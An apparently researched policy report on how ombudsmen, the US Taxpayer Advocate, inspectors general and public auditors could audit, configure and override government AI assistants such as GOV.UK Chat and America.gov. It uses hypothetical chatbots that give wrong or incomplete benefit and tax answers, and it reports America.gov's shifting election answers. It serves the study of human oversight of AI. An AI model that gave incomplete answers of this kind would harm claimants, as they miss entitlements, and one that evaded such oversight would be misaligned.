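# Ombudsmen, taxpayer advocates and inspectors general as independence models for government AI

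## Ombudsmen, advocates, inspectors general and the assistants governments now run

Most democracies have offices that check public agencies on behalf of the people who use or fund them. Some of these offices investigate complaints from individuals. Others argue the individual's case, or examine an agency's spending and conduct whether or not anybody has complained. All of them developed to oversee human officials, who write letters, make decisions and keep files. Governments have now begun to offer the public conversational AI systems that answer questions about benefits, taxes or passports and, before long, will carry out transactions. This report calls any such system that a public body offers to the public a "government assistant". These offices are the obvious candidates to oversee government assistants too, but whether each one could do so depends a good deal on its purpose.

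### Four kinds of office

An ombudsman is an independent official, usually appointed by a parliament, who investigates complaints against public bodies. Sweden created the first in its constitution of 1809 to supervise judges and officials on parliament's behalf, and gave the office the power to prosecute them. For more than a century, few countries besides Finland adopted the idea. Denmark's office, which opened in 1955, became the model for other countries. It worked mainly by investigating complaints, publishing criticism and recommending remedies. New Zealand and Norway passed ombudsman laws in 1962 and Britain in 1967, and more than a hundred countries now have such an office. Ombudsmen usually assess whether there was maladministration, meaning faulty conduct such as delay, wrong advice or unfair procedure, whether or not it breaks the law. They normally act on a complaint, but many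 can also open an investigation without one, known as an own-motion investigation.

The European Ombudsman, which oversees the institutions of the European Union, handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and opened 492 inquiries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. One inquiry, begun on the office's own initiative, looks at how 15 EU agencies manage staff who leave for the private sector. In 2024 the office found maladministration in the European Commission's long delays over applications to use dangerous chemicals. The Commission's reply did not take up the main recommendations. The ombudswoman could not order it to act, and in 2025 she closed the case by repeating that more had to change.

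An embedded advocate works inside an agency and has a legal duty to help the people the agency deals with. The best-known example is the US National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an office within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS set up a taxpayer ombudsman in 1979, and Congress replaced that post with a Taxpayer Advocate in 1996. After hearings on the mistreatment of taxpayers, Congress gave the office its present name and form in the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998. The advocate must help taxpayers resolve problems with the IRS, find out where taxpayers as a group run into trouble, and propose changes in practice and in law. A case typically begins when a taxpayer asks for help because they are in hardship or the ordinary channels have failed them. The office resolves cases, reports to Congress and, in some cases, issues orders to the IRS, which most ombudsmen cannot do.

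Inspectors general are US officials placed within an agency to audit and investigate it. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created them in twelve departments and agencies, after a run of fraud and waste in federal programmes, and there are now more than 70. An inspector general reports both to the head of the agency and to Congress. The office acts on its own plan, a hotline tip or a legislator's request, and it produces audit reports, recommendations and, where there may have been a crime, referrals to prosecutors. A benefit claimant can report misconduct to an inspector general but should not expect the office to resolve the claim. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, was among the original twelve. It now runs the federal government's AI assistant, so the assistant already falls within an inspector general's remit.

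Public auditors examine government spending and performance and usually report to the legislature. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General dates from 1866 and now heads the National Audit Office; the US equivalent, now the Government Accountability Office, dates from 1921. They audit annual accounts, examine subjects they choose themselves and, especially in the US, take requests from the legislature. They issue opinions on accounts and reports on whether a programme delivers what it should at a reasonable cost. Because they examine whole programmes, they treat an individual's grievance as at most a lead. This is less of a drawback when software treats thousands of people alike than it was when thousands of clerks handled cases separately.

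### Impartial investigation and advocacy

People often describe all these offices as being "on the citizen's side", and the offices encourage this. In the foreword to her report, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, says that defending citizens' rights is central to her work and also calls her office "an independent and impartial voice". The two descriptions are compatible only if defending people means finding out what happened and judging it by a standard that binds both parties, which is how an ombudsman protects them. If the agency behaved properly, the ombudsman does not uphold the complaint but explains why.

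The National Taxpayer Advocate has a duty to assist taxpayers, which means seeking the best outcome the law permits for the person who asked. Where a rule has two defensible readings, the advocate may press the one that favours the taxpayer. An ombudsman who routinely did the same would soon lose the trust of agencies, which would then be much less likely to follow the ombudsman's non-binding recommendations.

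Inspectors general and public auditors fit neither description very well. They are impartial about facts, but they work for the public as owner of the money, and in that role the public's interests can be quite opposed to a claimant's. So independence from the agency does not make an office the claimant's ally. For example, an audit that finds too many improper payments tends to lead to stricter checks on recipients.

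An impartial investigator overseeing an AI assistant would ask whether its answer was correct, clear and fair. An advocate would ask whether the answer contained what this person needed to get what the law allows, which a correct, clear and fair answer can still leave out. But an agency can more easily discount an advocate's criticism as partisan than criticism from an office that regularly rules in the agency's favour.

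### Two national assistants in late 2026

Britain's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, was built and is run by the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central team that runs the GOV.UK website. Users of the GOV.UK phone app who sign in and opt in can ask a question in ordinary language and get an answer that draws on some 80,000 pages of official guidance, with links to the source. GDS released it quietly on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. In those first seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) put the potential audience, the app's registered users, at 563,000 that May.

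GOV.UK Chat uses a private supplier's model. It first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT, as Trendall reports, and later moved to Claude, a model family from the US company Anthropic. GDS accesses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform. GDS says the system "does not attempt to provide advice". The system tells users not to share personal information and filters out any they do share, so it can explain the rules on a benefit but cannot look at anyone's claim.

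The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published more about performance than most operators do. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the app with 641. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the system now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. When it gets an answer wrong, it has often addressed only part of the question. GDS reported the same level of performance after the release, which would mean that roughly a thousand of the first 15,000 questions got an answer below the standard. The figures come from the body that runs the service, and outsiders cannot tell from them which topics or users had the worst answers.

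The service is still provisional. In August 2026 *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), called it "an experimental AI tool", and GDS's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) describes the app as a beta version. GDS planned to start testing ways to offer the assistant on the GOV.UK website later in 2026, and it is experimenting with systems that complete tasks for users. The assistant may also pass users to AI agents that individual departments run. Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* traces this idea to Ukraine's Diia.AI, the assistant in the country's widely used app for official documents and services.

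The American counterpart, America.gov, opened on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that GSA runs the site and the White House's National Design Studio built it. It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and its answers draw on about 29,000 government websites. According to Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, visitors can ask about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. They can also ask aloud in English, Spanish or French, or upload an agency's letter as a PDF and ask what it means. None of this requires an account. The site cannot yet file anything, but its operators promise applications and renewals in 2027, including for Medicare and passports.

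On the day of the launch, President Trump signed an executive order setting out the next stage. Stan reports that it gives the White House budget office 90 days, until late December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect their services. It covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year and excludes IRS tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that the order also promises that AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent, and that the site saves no conversations, according to its privacy page. Not saving conversations is good for privacy but makes it harder to establish later what the assistant told a particular person.

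The first two days showed, on a small scale, how little an outsider can find out. On 29 September America.gov answered questions about the 2020 presidential election from official records and contradicted the president's claim to have won it. On 30 September it refused to comment on past elections when asked the same question, as The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported, though it still contradicted him about inflation. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that colleagues in different places got different results that morning. By the time her article appeared, she was getting the original answers again.

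Political interference is one possible explanation. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent ones: the question may be borderline for what the model classifies as political, so the response varies by chance; Gemini and Grok may handle it differently; or the site may have served stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. GSA did not immediately respond to her questions about the site's guardrails. Outsiders could not tell which explanation is right without the instructions and a record of when they changed.

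### A claimant's question, and three things an overseer might do

Ordinary questions about benefits get less attention than elections but pose a harder problem. The British government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, includes the sample question "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" Pension Credit is a top-up for pensioners on low incomes. Suppose a benefits agency runs its own assistant, and a widow of 72 asks it that question. The assistant gives the standard weekly income threshold, says that people above it do not usually qualify, and links to the official page. She is a few pounds above the threshold, so she drops the matter. Everything the assistant told her was true, but it did not mention that living alone and receiving a disability benefit, as she does, can together raise the threshold, or that an award could also have opened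 the way to help with rent and heating.

Her interest is in receiving all that the law allows. The agency's legal duty is to pay exactly that, so on paper the two agree. The agency also has a budget, though, along with error and fraud figures to keep down and telephone lines to relieve; the same announcement| 

puts the load on some government call centres at around 100,000 calls a day. An assistant that gives short, cautious answers serves those aims well enough, and nobody at the agency need have wanted the widow to miss out.

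GOV.UK Chat is a milder case, because the Government Digital Service (GDS) pays no benefits and has no benefits budget to protect. It can also combine information about what separate departments offer. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) gives the example of a new parent who gets one answer covering support from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department. But departments are responsible for much of the guidance behind such answers, and a user handed over to a department's own agent would be in a position closer to the widow's.

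An overseer who wanted to help her could do three things. One is to audit the assistant, which means examining how it behaves. The overseer might ask it a few hundred versions of her question, varying the income, disability and living arrangements, then compare the answers with the law. The overseer might also read the system's instructions and whatever records exist.

Configuring the assistant means setting its instructions, sources and limits. Much of this happens in the system prompt, the standing text an operator gives a model before the user types anything. GDS made one such choice when it limited GOV.UK Chat to published guidance. For the widow, the useful change would be an instruction never to give a threshold without its main exceptions.

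Overriding the assistant means correcting, suspending or reversing what it does. An overseer with this power could have the faulty answer withdrawn, or stop the assistant from answering questions about Pension Credit until it is fixed. Once assistants file applications, overriding them will also include undoing transactions.

An existing office may suit one of these three jobs and be wrong for another, so each job needs its own test. Auditing resembles the work of inspectors general and public auditors, and ombudsmen also investigate, though mostly one complaint at a time. Configuring is closer to management, and an office that helped write an assistant's instructions would later have to judge its own work. The law on inspectors general forbids agency heads from giving them operating responsibilities. Overriding requires the power to give orders, which ombudsmen normally lack and the National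 Taxpayer Advocate has only within limits.

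## The National Taxpayer Advocate, an advocate inside the tax agency

An act of Congress authorizes the National Taxpayer Advocate to issue orders in a single taxpayer's case. The head of the IRS has also delegated to her the authority to issue directives, which apply to a whole group of taxpayers but are much weaker than those orders. If an IRS chatbot misinformed the public, she would need a directive to get it changed for everyone.

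### How the statute protects an insider

Section 7803(c) of the *Internal Revenue Code* places the Advocate inside the IRS but includes rules meant to limit the agency's power over her. The Secretary of the Treasury appoints her after consulting an oversight board and the IRS Commissioner, who heads the agency. She reports directly to the Commissioner. She must have a background in customer service and tax law and have represented individual taxpayers. She cannot have worked for the IRS in the two years before her appointment, and she must agree not to work there for five years after leaving the post, which prevents IRS executives from rewarding a lenient Advocate with a good job during that time. Work in the Advocate's own office is exempt from these restrictions, so her deputy can succeed her.

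The Advocate sends two reports a year to the tax committees of the House and Senate. The report due in June sets out her objectives, and the one due in December describes the ten most serious problems taxpayers face and lists what the IRS has done about her recommendations. Where the IRS has done nothing, she must give the reasons and identify the official responsible. The Commissioner, the Treasury and the White House budget office cannot review the reports before the committees receive them, although the Treasury can check statistics.

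The National Taxpayer Advocate also appoints local taxpayer advocates, at least one in each state, and can dismiss them. Their offices have their own telephone lines and postal addresses. At the first meeting, a local advocate must tell the taxpayer that the office operates independently of the rest of the IRS. The advocate may decide not to tell the IRS what the taxpayer said, or even that the taxpayer came. This is weaker than a lawyer's duty of confidentiality because the advocate, not the taxpayer, decides what to disclose. But it lets people explain an awkward situation without automatically informing the agency that may be pursuing them, whereas anyone who types the same facts into an IRS chatbot has in effect told the IRS.

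### An order in one taxpayer's case

A Taxpayer Assistance Order requires the IRS to act, or to stop acting, in one taxpayer's case. The Advocate can act without an application from the taxpayer. The main test under section 7811 (U.S. Code, *Taxpayer Assistance Orders*, 2016) is whether the taxpayer is suffering or about to suffer a "significant hardship" because of how the IRS is administering the tax laws. Significant hardship includes an immediate threat of adverse action, a delay of more than 30 days in resolving an account problem, significant costs such as professional fees, and lasting or irreparable harm.

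The IRS's *13.1.20 TAS Taxpayer Assistance Orders (TAOs)* (2025), part of the agency's staff manual, sets out the procedure for these orders. Its forms of significant hardship include the failure of a system or procedure to operate as intended, which would arguably cover a chatbot that gives wrong answers.

A member of the Advocate's staff first asks the responsible IRS unit to fix the problem. If the unit refuses or does not respond, the local advocate can issue an order. The order states the facts, the law and the hardship, and sets one date for a reply and another for the action. The hardship must exist on the day the order goes out, so an earlier finding of hardship is not enough.

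The IRS official who receives the order must comply or appeal in writing. The appeal goes first to the local advocate who issued the order, who can withdraw it, change it or stand by it. If the two sides still disagree, the dispute moves up through more senior staff in both the Advocate's office and the IRS. The early rounds generally take a week or two each. Once the dispute reaches the Advocate, each side generally has 30 days to respond. On the IRS's side, only the Commissioner or Deputy Commissioner can modify or rescind an order, and whoever does so must give the Advocate written reasons. Until then, the IRS may not do anything that would prejudice the taxpayer on the matters the order covers. The Advocate must report to Congress any order that the IRS did not honour in time.

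These orders have limits that matter for an AI system. An order can only require what the law already permits. The Advocate cannot use one to decide how much tax somebody owes, but can use it to make the IRS reconsider a decision, speed it up or have a more senior official review it. Section 7811 extends orders to private firms that collect tax debts for the IRS but mentions no other contractors. If a supplier ran a chatbot for the agency, the Advocate would have to send the order to the IRS office in charge of the contract.

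When an IRS employee is not following the agency's published guidance, the Advocate must weigh the case for an order in the way most favourable to the taxpayer. Another difficulty is that this rule may not apply when a chatbot contradicts the guidance, since a chatbot is not an employee. Congress could settle the point by adding a few words to the rule.

### A directive for a group of taxpayers

In March 1998 the IRS Commissioner, Charles Rossotti, delegated to the Advocate the authority to issue Taxpayer Advocate Directives. A directive can require a change of procedure or grant relief to a group of taxpayers or to all taxpayers. The IRS's *13.9.1 Procedures for Taxpayer Advocate Directives* (2025), which took effect on 12 December 2025, contains the current rules.

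The Advocate normally begins with informal talks and then sends a proposed directive to the head of the responsible division. The division has 90 days to reply unless she sets a shorter period of at least 15 days. If it disagrees, it must explain why in writing and may suggest another solution. She then has 60 days to tell the division whether she accepts its answer or will take the matter further.

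If she goes further, she sends the directive itself to the Deputy Commissioner, who must comply with it, modify it or rescind it by a deadline 45 to 90 days after she issues it. A Deputy Commissioner who modifies or rescinds the directive must give written reasons. The Advocate then has the same length of time to appeal to the Commissioner. If she does not appeal, the Deputy Commissioner's decision is final. If she does, the Commissioner has 90 days to make the agency comply or explain in writing why it will not. She cannot appeal further. She must tell Congress about any directive the IRS did not honour in time, and her office may publish the directive and the agency's response.

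Under the manual, she can skip the proposal when the problem is immediate and delay would significantly harm taxpayers. The manual's example is a plan to cut essential services in a filing season five months away.

A Taxpayer Advocate Directive is weak partly because it rests on delegated authority. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 set deadlines and a duty to report, but only for directives issued "pursuant to a delegation of authority" from the Commissioner. If the Commissioner withdrew the delegation, there would be no directives for those deadlines to cover. By contrast, the power to issue Taxpayer Assistance Orders comes from section 7811, so only Congress can take it away.

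Second, the agency may "continue normal operations" while a directive is pending, provided it does nothing that would make it impossible to comply later. This rule protects taxpayers against irreversible steps, such as closing an office. It would not stop a chatbot from giving a disputed answer, because the agency can correct the chatbot later, even though it cannot undo what people did in the meantime.

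### A wrong answer about a deadline

Suppose an IRS chatbot answers questions about tax liens, the government's legal claims on the property of people who owe tax. When the IRS files public notice of a lien, the taxpayer has 30 days from the agency's letter to request a formal hearing. A shopkeeper asks about the deadline on day 10, and the chatbot tells her it is 60 days. She takes her time gathering papers and sends in her request on day 50. The IRS rejects it as late and warns that it may seize money from her bank account.

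She goes to her local taxpayer advocate. The threatened seizure is an immediate threat of adverse action, so she probably meets the test for hardship. If the IRS will not hold off voluntarily, the local advocate can order it to wait. But the local advocate cannot get her the hearing she missed because of the chatbot. Under the manual, which covers nearly the same situation without a chatbot, staff should not press for a hearing once the period has expired. They can help the taxpayer get an "equivalent hearing" instead, or ask for the lien to be released or withdrawn if the facts and the law support it. An equivalent hearing covers similar ground but does not give her the same right to go to court afterwards.

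Meanwhile, the chatbot still gives everyone else the 60-day answer. The local advocate's office could issue a "bulk" order covering many cases, but it would need to know who the other taxpayers are, and people who asked anonymously may not know they have a problem. To correct the chatbot for everyone, the Advocate would propose a directive for the IRS to fix the answer or stop the chatbot from answering questions about liens until it does. The table shows how long a dispute could take.

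| Step | Default or maximum periods | No proposal, 45-day periods |
|---|---|---|
| Division replies to the proposed directive | 90 days | – |
| Advocate says whether she will go further | 60 days | – |
| Deputy Commissioner complies, modifies or rescinds | 90 days | 45 days |
| Advocate appeals to the Commissioner | 90 days | 45 days |
| Commissioner complies or gives reasons | 90 days | 90 days |
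| Total | 420 days | 180 days |

If 200 people a week asked about the deadline, about 12,000 would get the wrong answer during the 420 days of the longer route and about 5,100 during the 180 days of the shorter one. The Advocate could cut the routes to 270 and 135 days by acting on the day she received each reply. She cannot shorten the IRS's own periods, and extensions at the proposal stage could make the longer route even longer. The main tax filing season lasts about eleven or twelve weeks, so a directive issued on its first day could still be in dispute after the season ended.

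The IRS would be unlikely to contest a correction to a plainly wrong deadline. Somebody in the Advocate's office would call, and the agency would probably change the answer within days. The long timetable matters more when an answer is accurate but incomplete, like the one the widow got about Pension Credit. Suppose the chatbot tells people who cannot pay their tax bill how to arrange instalments but never mentions that the IRS must release a levy (a seizure of property or money to pay the debt) when it causes economic hardship. The Advocate would want every such answer to include this. The division might reply that its answer is correct, that most people who ask do not qualify, and that longer answers confuse users. Under the rules for directives, the agency's version stays in place until this disagreement about how to configure the system is over.

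### How often the IRS agrees

Directives are meant for urgent and significant problems. The Advocate asks for most changes through recommendations in her annual report, and the Commissioner must have procedures for formally responding to each one within three months. The IRS fully or partly agreed to 42 (55%) of the 77 administrative recommendations in the 2024 report. The 2025 report contains 64 more. Some recommendations concern software, such as her office's proposal that the IRS use an algorithm to screen for taxpayers likely to be in hardship.

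It is hard to judge how good 55% is, because the figure counts partial agreement as full agreement, and an agency can agree to a change and then take years to make it. But the figure also leaves out problems that the two sides settled before the report, which may be where an insider has the most influence. The refusals do not show that the IRS was wrong, since an advocate who had every recommendation accepted would probably be asking for too little.

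The Advocate, Erin Collins, praises the IRS as well as criticising it. *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she said the agency had "performed better than expected in most respects" during the filing season, but that taxpayers who needed help often struggled to get it. The same distinction is useful for judging chatbots, because a system can handle the great majority of questions well and still fail many of the people with complicated cases, who are the most likely to come to the Advocate's office.

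### Lawyers, staff and files

When the IRS rejects a recommendation, the Advocate can also ask Congress to require the change. For years she has asked it to strengthen her own office. In 2025 she set out three weaknesses in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Clarify That the National Taxpayer Advocate May Hire Legal Counsel* and the two recommendations that follow it. (The Taxpayer Advocate Service is the office's everyday name.)

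The first weakness is that the IRS can stop the office from hiring its own attorneys. The office had employed attorneys since 2004 with the Commissioner's approval, but in 2015 the IRS refused for the first time to let it replace those who left. The IRS cited a Treasury rule that nearly all the department's lawyers must work for its General Counsel. The rule exempts Treasury's inspectors general but not the Advocate. She can ask the IRS Chief Counsel for advice, but that office also gives the IRS the interpretations she may want to challenge. As a stopgap she has hired lawyers as "legal administrative specialists", a title that she says puts off many good candidates.

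The second concerns staff. The statute gives her independent control over local office employees, who mainly work on individual cases. It does not mention her national office staff, who press for changes in IRS policy and so are more likely to annoy senior officials. In recent years, IRS executives have reviewed and approved her senior managers' performance ratings. Ratings can affect bonuses, so these managers may have a financial reason to avoid displeasing the executives.

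The third concerns access to information and is the most important for overseeing a chatbot. She says her office generally has significant access to the agency's systems and data. But the IRS has sometimes refused to give her office audit files for cases it was handling, or legal advice that the Chief Counsel had given to other parts of the agency. It has also kept her staff out of meetings that taxpayers had asked them to attend, and withheld information she wanted for her reports on wider problems. Nina Olson, a former Advocate, has described how members of Congress struggled to design an office close enough to the IRS to learn about its plans but able to resist pressure to agree with its leaders. The refusals suggest that being inside the agency does not guarantee the access that was supposed to justify putting the office there.

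Congress is considering a bill that deals with all three. Senators Mike Crapo, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act* (2026) on 26 February 2026. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of Title IV as introduced, the bill would let the Advocate hire lawyers who report to her, though their legal opinions would not bind the Treasury. It would also give her control over personnel decisions for all her staff. The IRS would have to give her office all the information, including legal advice, that it needs for its statutory duties, normally within two weeks, and failures would go into a report to Congress. Her staff could attend meetings with the IRS at a taxpayer's request.

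The access provision, if Congress passed it in that form, would probably cover a chatbot's instructions, test results and stored conversations, at least where the IRS held them. The bill does not appear to strengthen directives, so it would help the Advocate find faults in a chatbot without giving her more power to make the IRS fix them.

Title IV also covers government shutdowns, when automated enforcement can continue while the staff who might help the people affected are furloughed. The bill would let the IRS and the Advocate's office keep helping taxpayers in economic hardship and complying with assistance orders. A chatbot could create the same problem if it kept answering questions during a shutdown with fewer people available to deal with its mistakes.

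The bill has wide support but little time left to pass. The Senate Finance Committee approved it 26 to 1 on 30 July 2026, with only Senator Elizabeth Warren opposed, according to Roll Call's *IRS modernization bill approved by Senate panel* (2026). The full Senate passed it without objection on 30 September. *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House* (Erb, 2026) explained that the Senate put the text into a narrower tax bill, H.R. 5349, which the House had already passed. The House must still agree to the new version. On 10 November business groups were urging it to do so, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act* (2026). If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and have to be reintroduced.

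In 2025 the House passed a separate National Taxpayer Advocate Enhancement Act (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025). An earlier bill of that name would have let the Advocate hire her own lawyers. The present bill is evidence of her influence even if it fails. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) counted about 40 of the 68 provisions in an earlier draft as resembling its own recommendations.

### AI agents in the Advocate's own office

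In November 2025 the IRS announced that it was introducing Agentforce, a system of AI agents from the software company Salesforce, in the Taxpayer Advocate Service and two other offices. These were the Office of Chief Counsel, which represents the IRS in court, and the Office of Appeals, which reviews disputes between taxpayers and the agency. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* reports that the agents summarise cases and search for information. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, told Axios that they cannot make final decisions or pay out money. By then, the IRS workforce had fallen that year from roughly 100,000 employees to 75,000.

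The Advocate's office has good reason to use the agents. Its cases can involve years of letters, account records and earlier decisions, and taxpayers often come to the office because of a delay. If a summary saves an employee an hour of reading, that hour can go to another taxpayer. The office also relied on the agency's computer systems long before the agents arrived, because it has to look at IRS accounts to resolve problems in them.

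A summary still affects a case when a person makes the decision. If it leaves out a medical bill or a threatened eviction, the employee reading it may not see the significant hardship required for an order. A summary might also repeat the IRS's account of a dispute more fully than the taxpayer's, because the IRS produced most of the documents in the file. The Advocate's staff could test for this by comparing a sample of summaries with the full files and counting how often the summaries left out facts that supported the taxpayer. To be confident in the results, they would also need to know when the AI agents' instructions or underlying model had changed.

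The arrangement may also weaken confidentiality. A local advocate may decide not to tell the IRS what a taxpayer said, but that decision offers little protection if the conversation goes into a system that other IRS staff can search. Access controls can prevent this, and nothing in Axios's report suggests that Chief Counsel's lawyers can see the Advocate's records. But both offices use the product, and they can be on opposite sides of a dispute. Rob Fitzpatrick, a senior lawyer in the Chief Counsel's office, told Axios that he wanted to use AI to go "head-to-head" with law firms. Some of those firms' clients may also be getting help from the Advocate's staff.

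How much this reduces the office's independence therefore depends on the contract and the system's settings: who can change the agents' instructions, who can read what they store, and whether the Advocate can switch them off without the agency's permission. If the IRS controls all of these, it has some influence over how the Advocate's staff see their own cases, even if nobody at the agency tries to use it. The Advocate would also find it harder to demand access to an IRS chatbot's instructions and records if she lacked the same access to the agents in her own office.

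## Where an overseer sits and who can remove its head

The National Taxpayer Advocate is close enough to the IRS to learn its plans, but depends on it for money and information. Other offices give up some of that closeness so that the agency they check cannot choose or dismiss their head or cut their funding. The table compares the Advocate with an inspector general at a large US agency, the European Ombudsman, and Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General.

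| | Embedded advocate (National Taxpayer Advocate) | Inspector general (large US agency) | External ombudsman (European Ombudsman) | Public auditor (UK Comptroller and Auditor General) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Treasury Secretary, after consulting the head of the IRS and an oversight board | President, with the Senate's consent | European Parliament | The monarch, on a motion of the House of Commons |
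| Term | Not fixed | Not fixed | Same as Parliament's (five years), renewable | Ten years, not renewable |
| Removal | No special grounds or notice in the statute | President, with 30 days' notice and written reasons to Congress | EU Court of Justice, at Parliament's request, for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the post | The monarch, at the request of both Houses |
| Budget | Part of the IRS's | Separate account; Congress sees the original request | Own section of the EU budget | A parliamentary commission examines it |
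| Access to records | Broad, but the IRS has refused some files | Direct, by law, with subpoena power | EU bodies must supply what she requests, with special rules for classified papers | Legal right to documents needed for audits |
| Chance to act early | Good | Fair | Limited: most inquiries follow complaints | Limited: most work follows the spending |
| Loyalty to the individual | Duty to assist | None | Impartial | None |

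Suppose the benefits agency in the widow's case decides in January that its assistant's answers are too long, and plans to start leaving out the exceptions in April. An embedded advocate at the planning meeting can object before anyone receives a shortened answer. An inspector general may hear about the plan from an employee. An ombudsman will probably learn of it from a complaint, and the widow is unlikely to make one because she does not know what she missed. A public auditor might examine the programme a year or two later and could estimate how much people had lost.

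If the agency resents the criticism, the auditor and the ombudsman are better placed than an embedded advocate. The benefits minister cannot dismiss them, but the advocate may owe her job to that minister. She may also have to be discreet, since officials will stop inviting her to meetings if she publishes every draft she sees.

### How Congress built inspectors general

Inspectors general are meant to combine early knowledge and independence in one office, so they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The head generally supervises the inspector general but cannot stop an audit or investigation, except in some cases involving national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes the other protections. Inspectors general hire their own staff, have direct access to the agency's records and can subpoena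 documents from others. When the president proposes less money than an inspector general asked for, Congress can see both figures.

Twice a year, each inspector general gives the agency head a report that includes recommendations the agency has not carried out. The head has 30 days to send it to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the inspector general sends the head a report known as a seven-day letter, which the head must pass to Congress within a week. A chatbot that gave thousands of taxpayers the wrong deadline might qualify. Congress would then know about it within days, whereas a dispute over a Taxpayer Advocate Directive can last 420 days. But the letter only informs Congress, so the chatbot could keep giving the wrong deadline until the agency corrected it.

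An inspector general normally oversees a single agency, which makes it hard to oversee an assistant that serves the whole government. GSA's inspector general can examine how the agency runs America.gov and trace its payments to contractors. But a White House team built the site, and the White House has no inspector general. As other departments connect their services, each one's inspector general will see a different part of the same conversation. Congress addressed a similar problem during the pandemic by creating a committee of inspectors general to track relief money across agencies. It has since extended the committee's life to 2034, partly because its data analysis proved useful.

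Congress has tightened the rule on removal in stages. Since 2008 presidents have had to tell Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general. In 2020 President Trump gave notice of removals but said only that he no longer had confidence in the officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* records that a bipartisan group of senators considered this explanation insufficient. In 2022 Congress therefore required the notice to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service 2025). The notice must also mention any inquiry into the inspector general. These requirements do not limit a president's reasons for removing an inspector general. President Biden removed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board under the new rule in 2024.

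### January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. They received two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*, the case that followed. Congress had not received 30 days' notice or reasons for each dismissal. The agencies then cut the inspectors general off from devices, networks and buildings.

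Eight of them sued in February, including those at the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*, but refused to reinstate them. A court normally orders reinstatement only to prevent harm that it could not repair later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported that Reyes reasoned the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, and held that being unable to work for those 30 days was not such a harm.

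The ruling did not reinstate anyone or award any money. Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided a pending case on removal power. She also left open whether the notice rule is constitutional.

Congress wrote the notice rule to protect its own chance to object before a dismissal took effect. When the president ignored the rule, the dismissed officials could sue most easily, and a court judged that they had lost a month's work. A future statute could make a dismissal without notice ineffective until the notice period has run. That would make the remedy clearer, but it would probably keep the official in office for only the same month.

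Congress could have enforced the rule politically. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action* argued that Congress can protect officials by making it politically damaging to remove them, provided it is willing to accept the political consequences. Senators asked the president for the missing notice and reasons, but he had not replied by the time of the ruling, according to CBS News. By then the Senate had already confirmed a new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reported that she had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. The Senate could have withheld its consent until the president gave his reasons.

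Some of the structure survived, including the rules for filling vacancies. When an inspector general's post falls vacant, the designated deputy takes over automatically, and the president may substitute only someone with recent experience in an inspector general's office. The offices therefore kept working, although the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank critical of the administration, counted 28 without a Senate-confirmed head late that year.

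Katz and Alms found that inspectors general at cabinet departments also issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. It is hard to say how much of this drop is due to the dismissals, because a government shutdown took up 43 of those 182 days and the Congressional Research Service also points to cuts in staff and budgets. The number of reports is also a poor measure of independence, since a timid office can publish many harmless ones.

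### The council's money

Inspectors general share a Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which trains their staff, sets some of their standards, investigates complaints against them and runs the public archive of their reports. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* put its needs at $22.5 million, of which only $1.85 million would come directly from Congress. Nearly all the rest would come from the inspectors general's own budgets.

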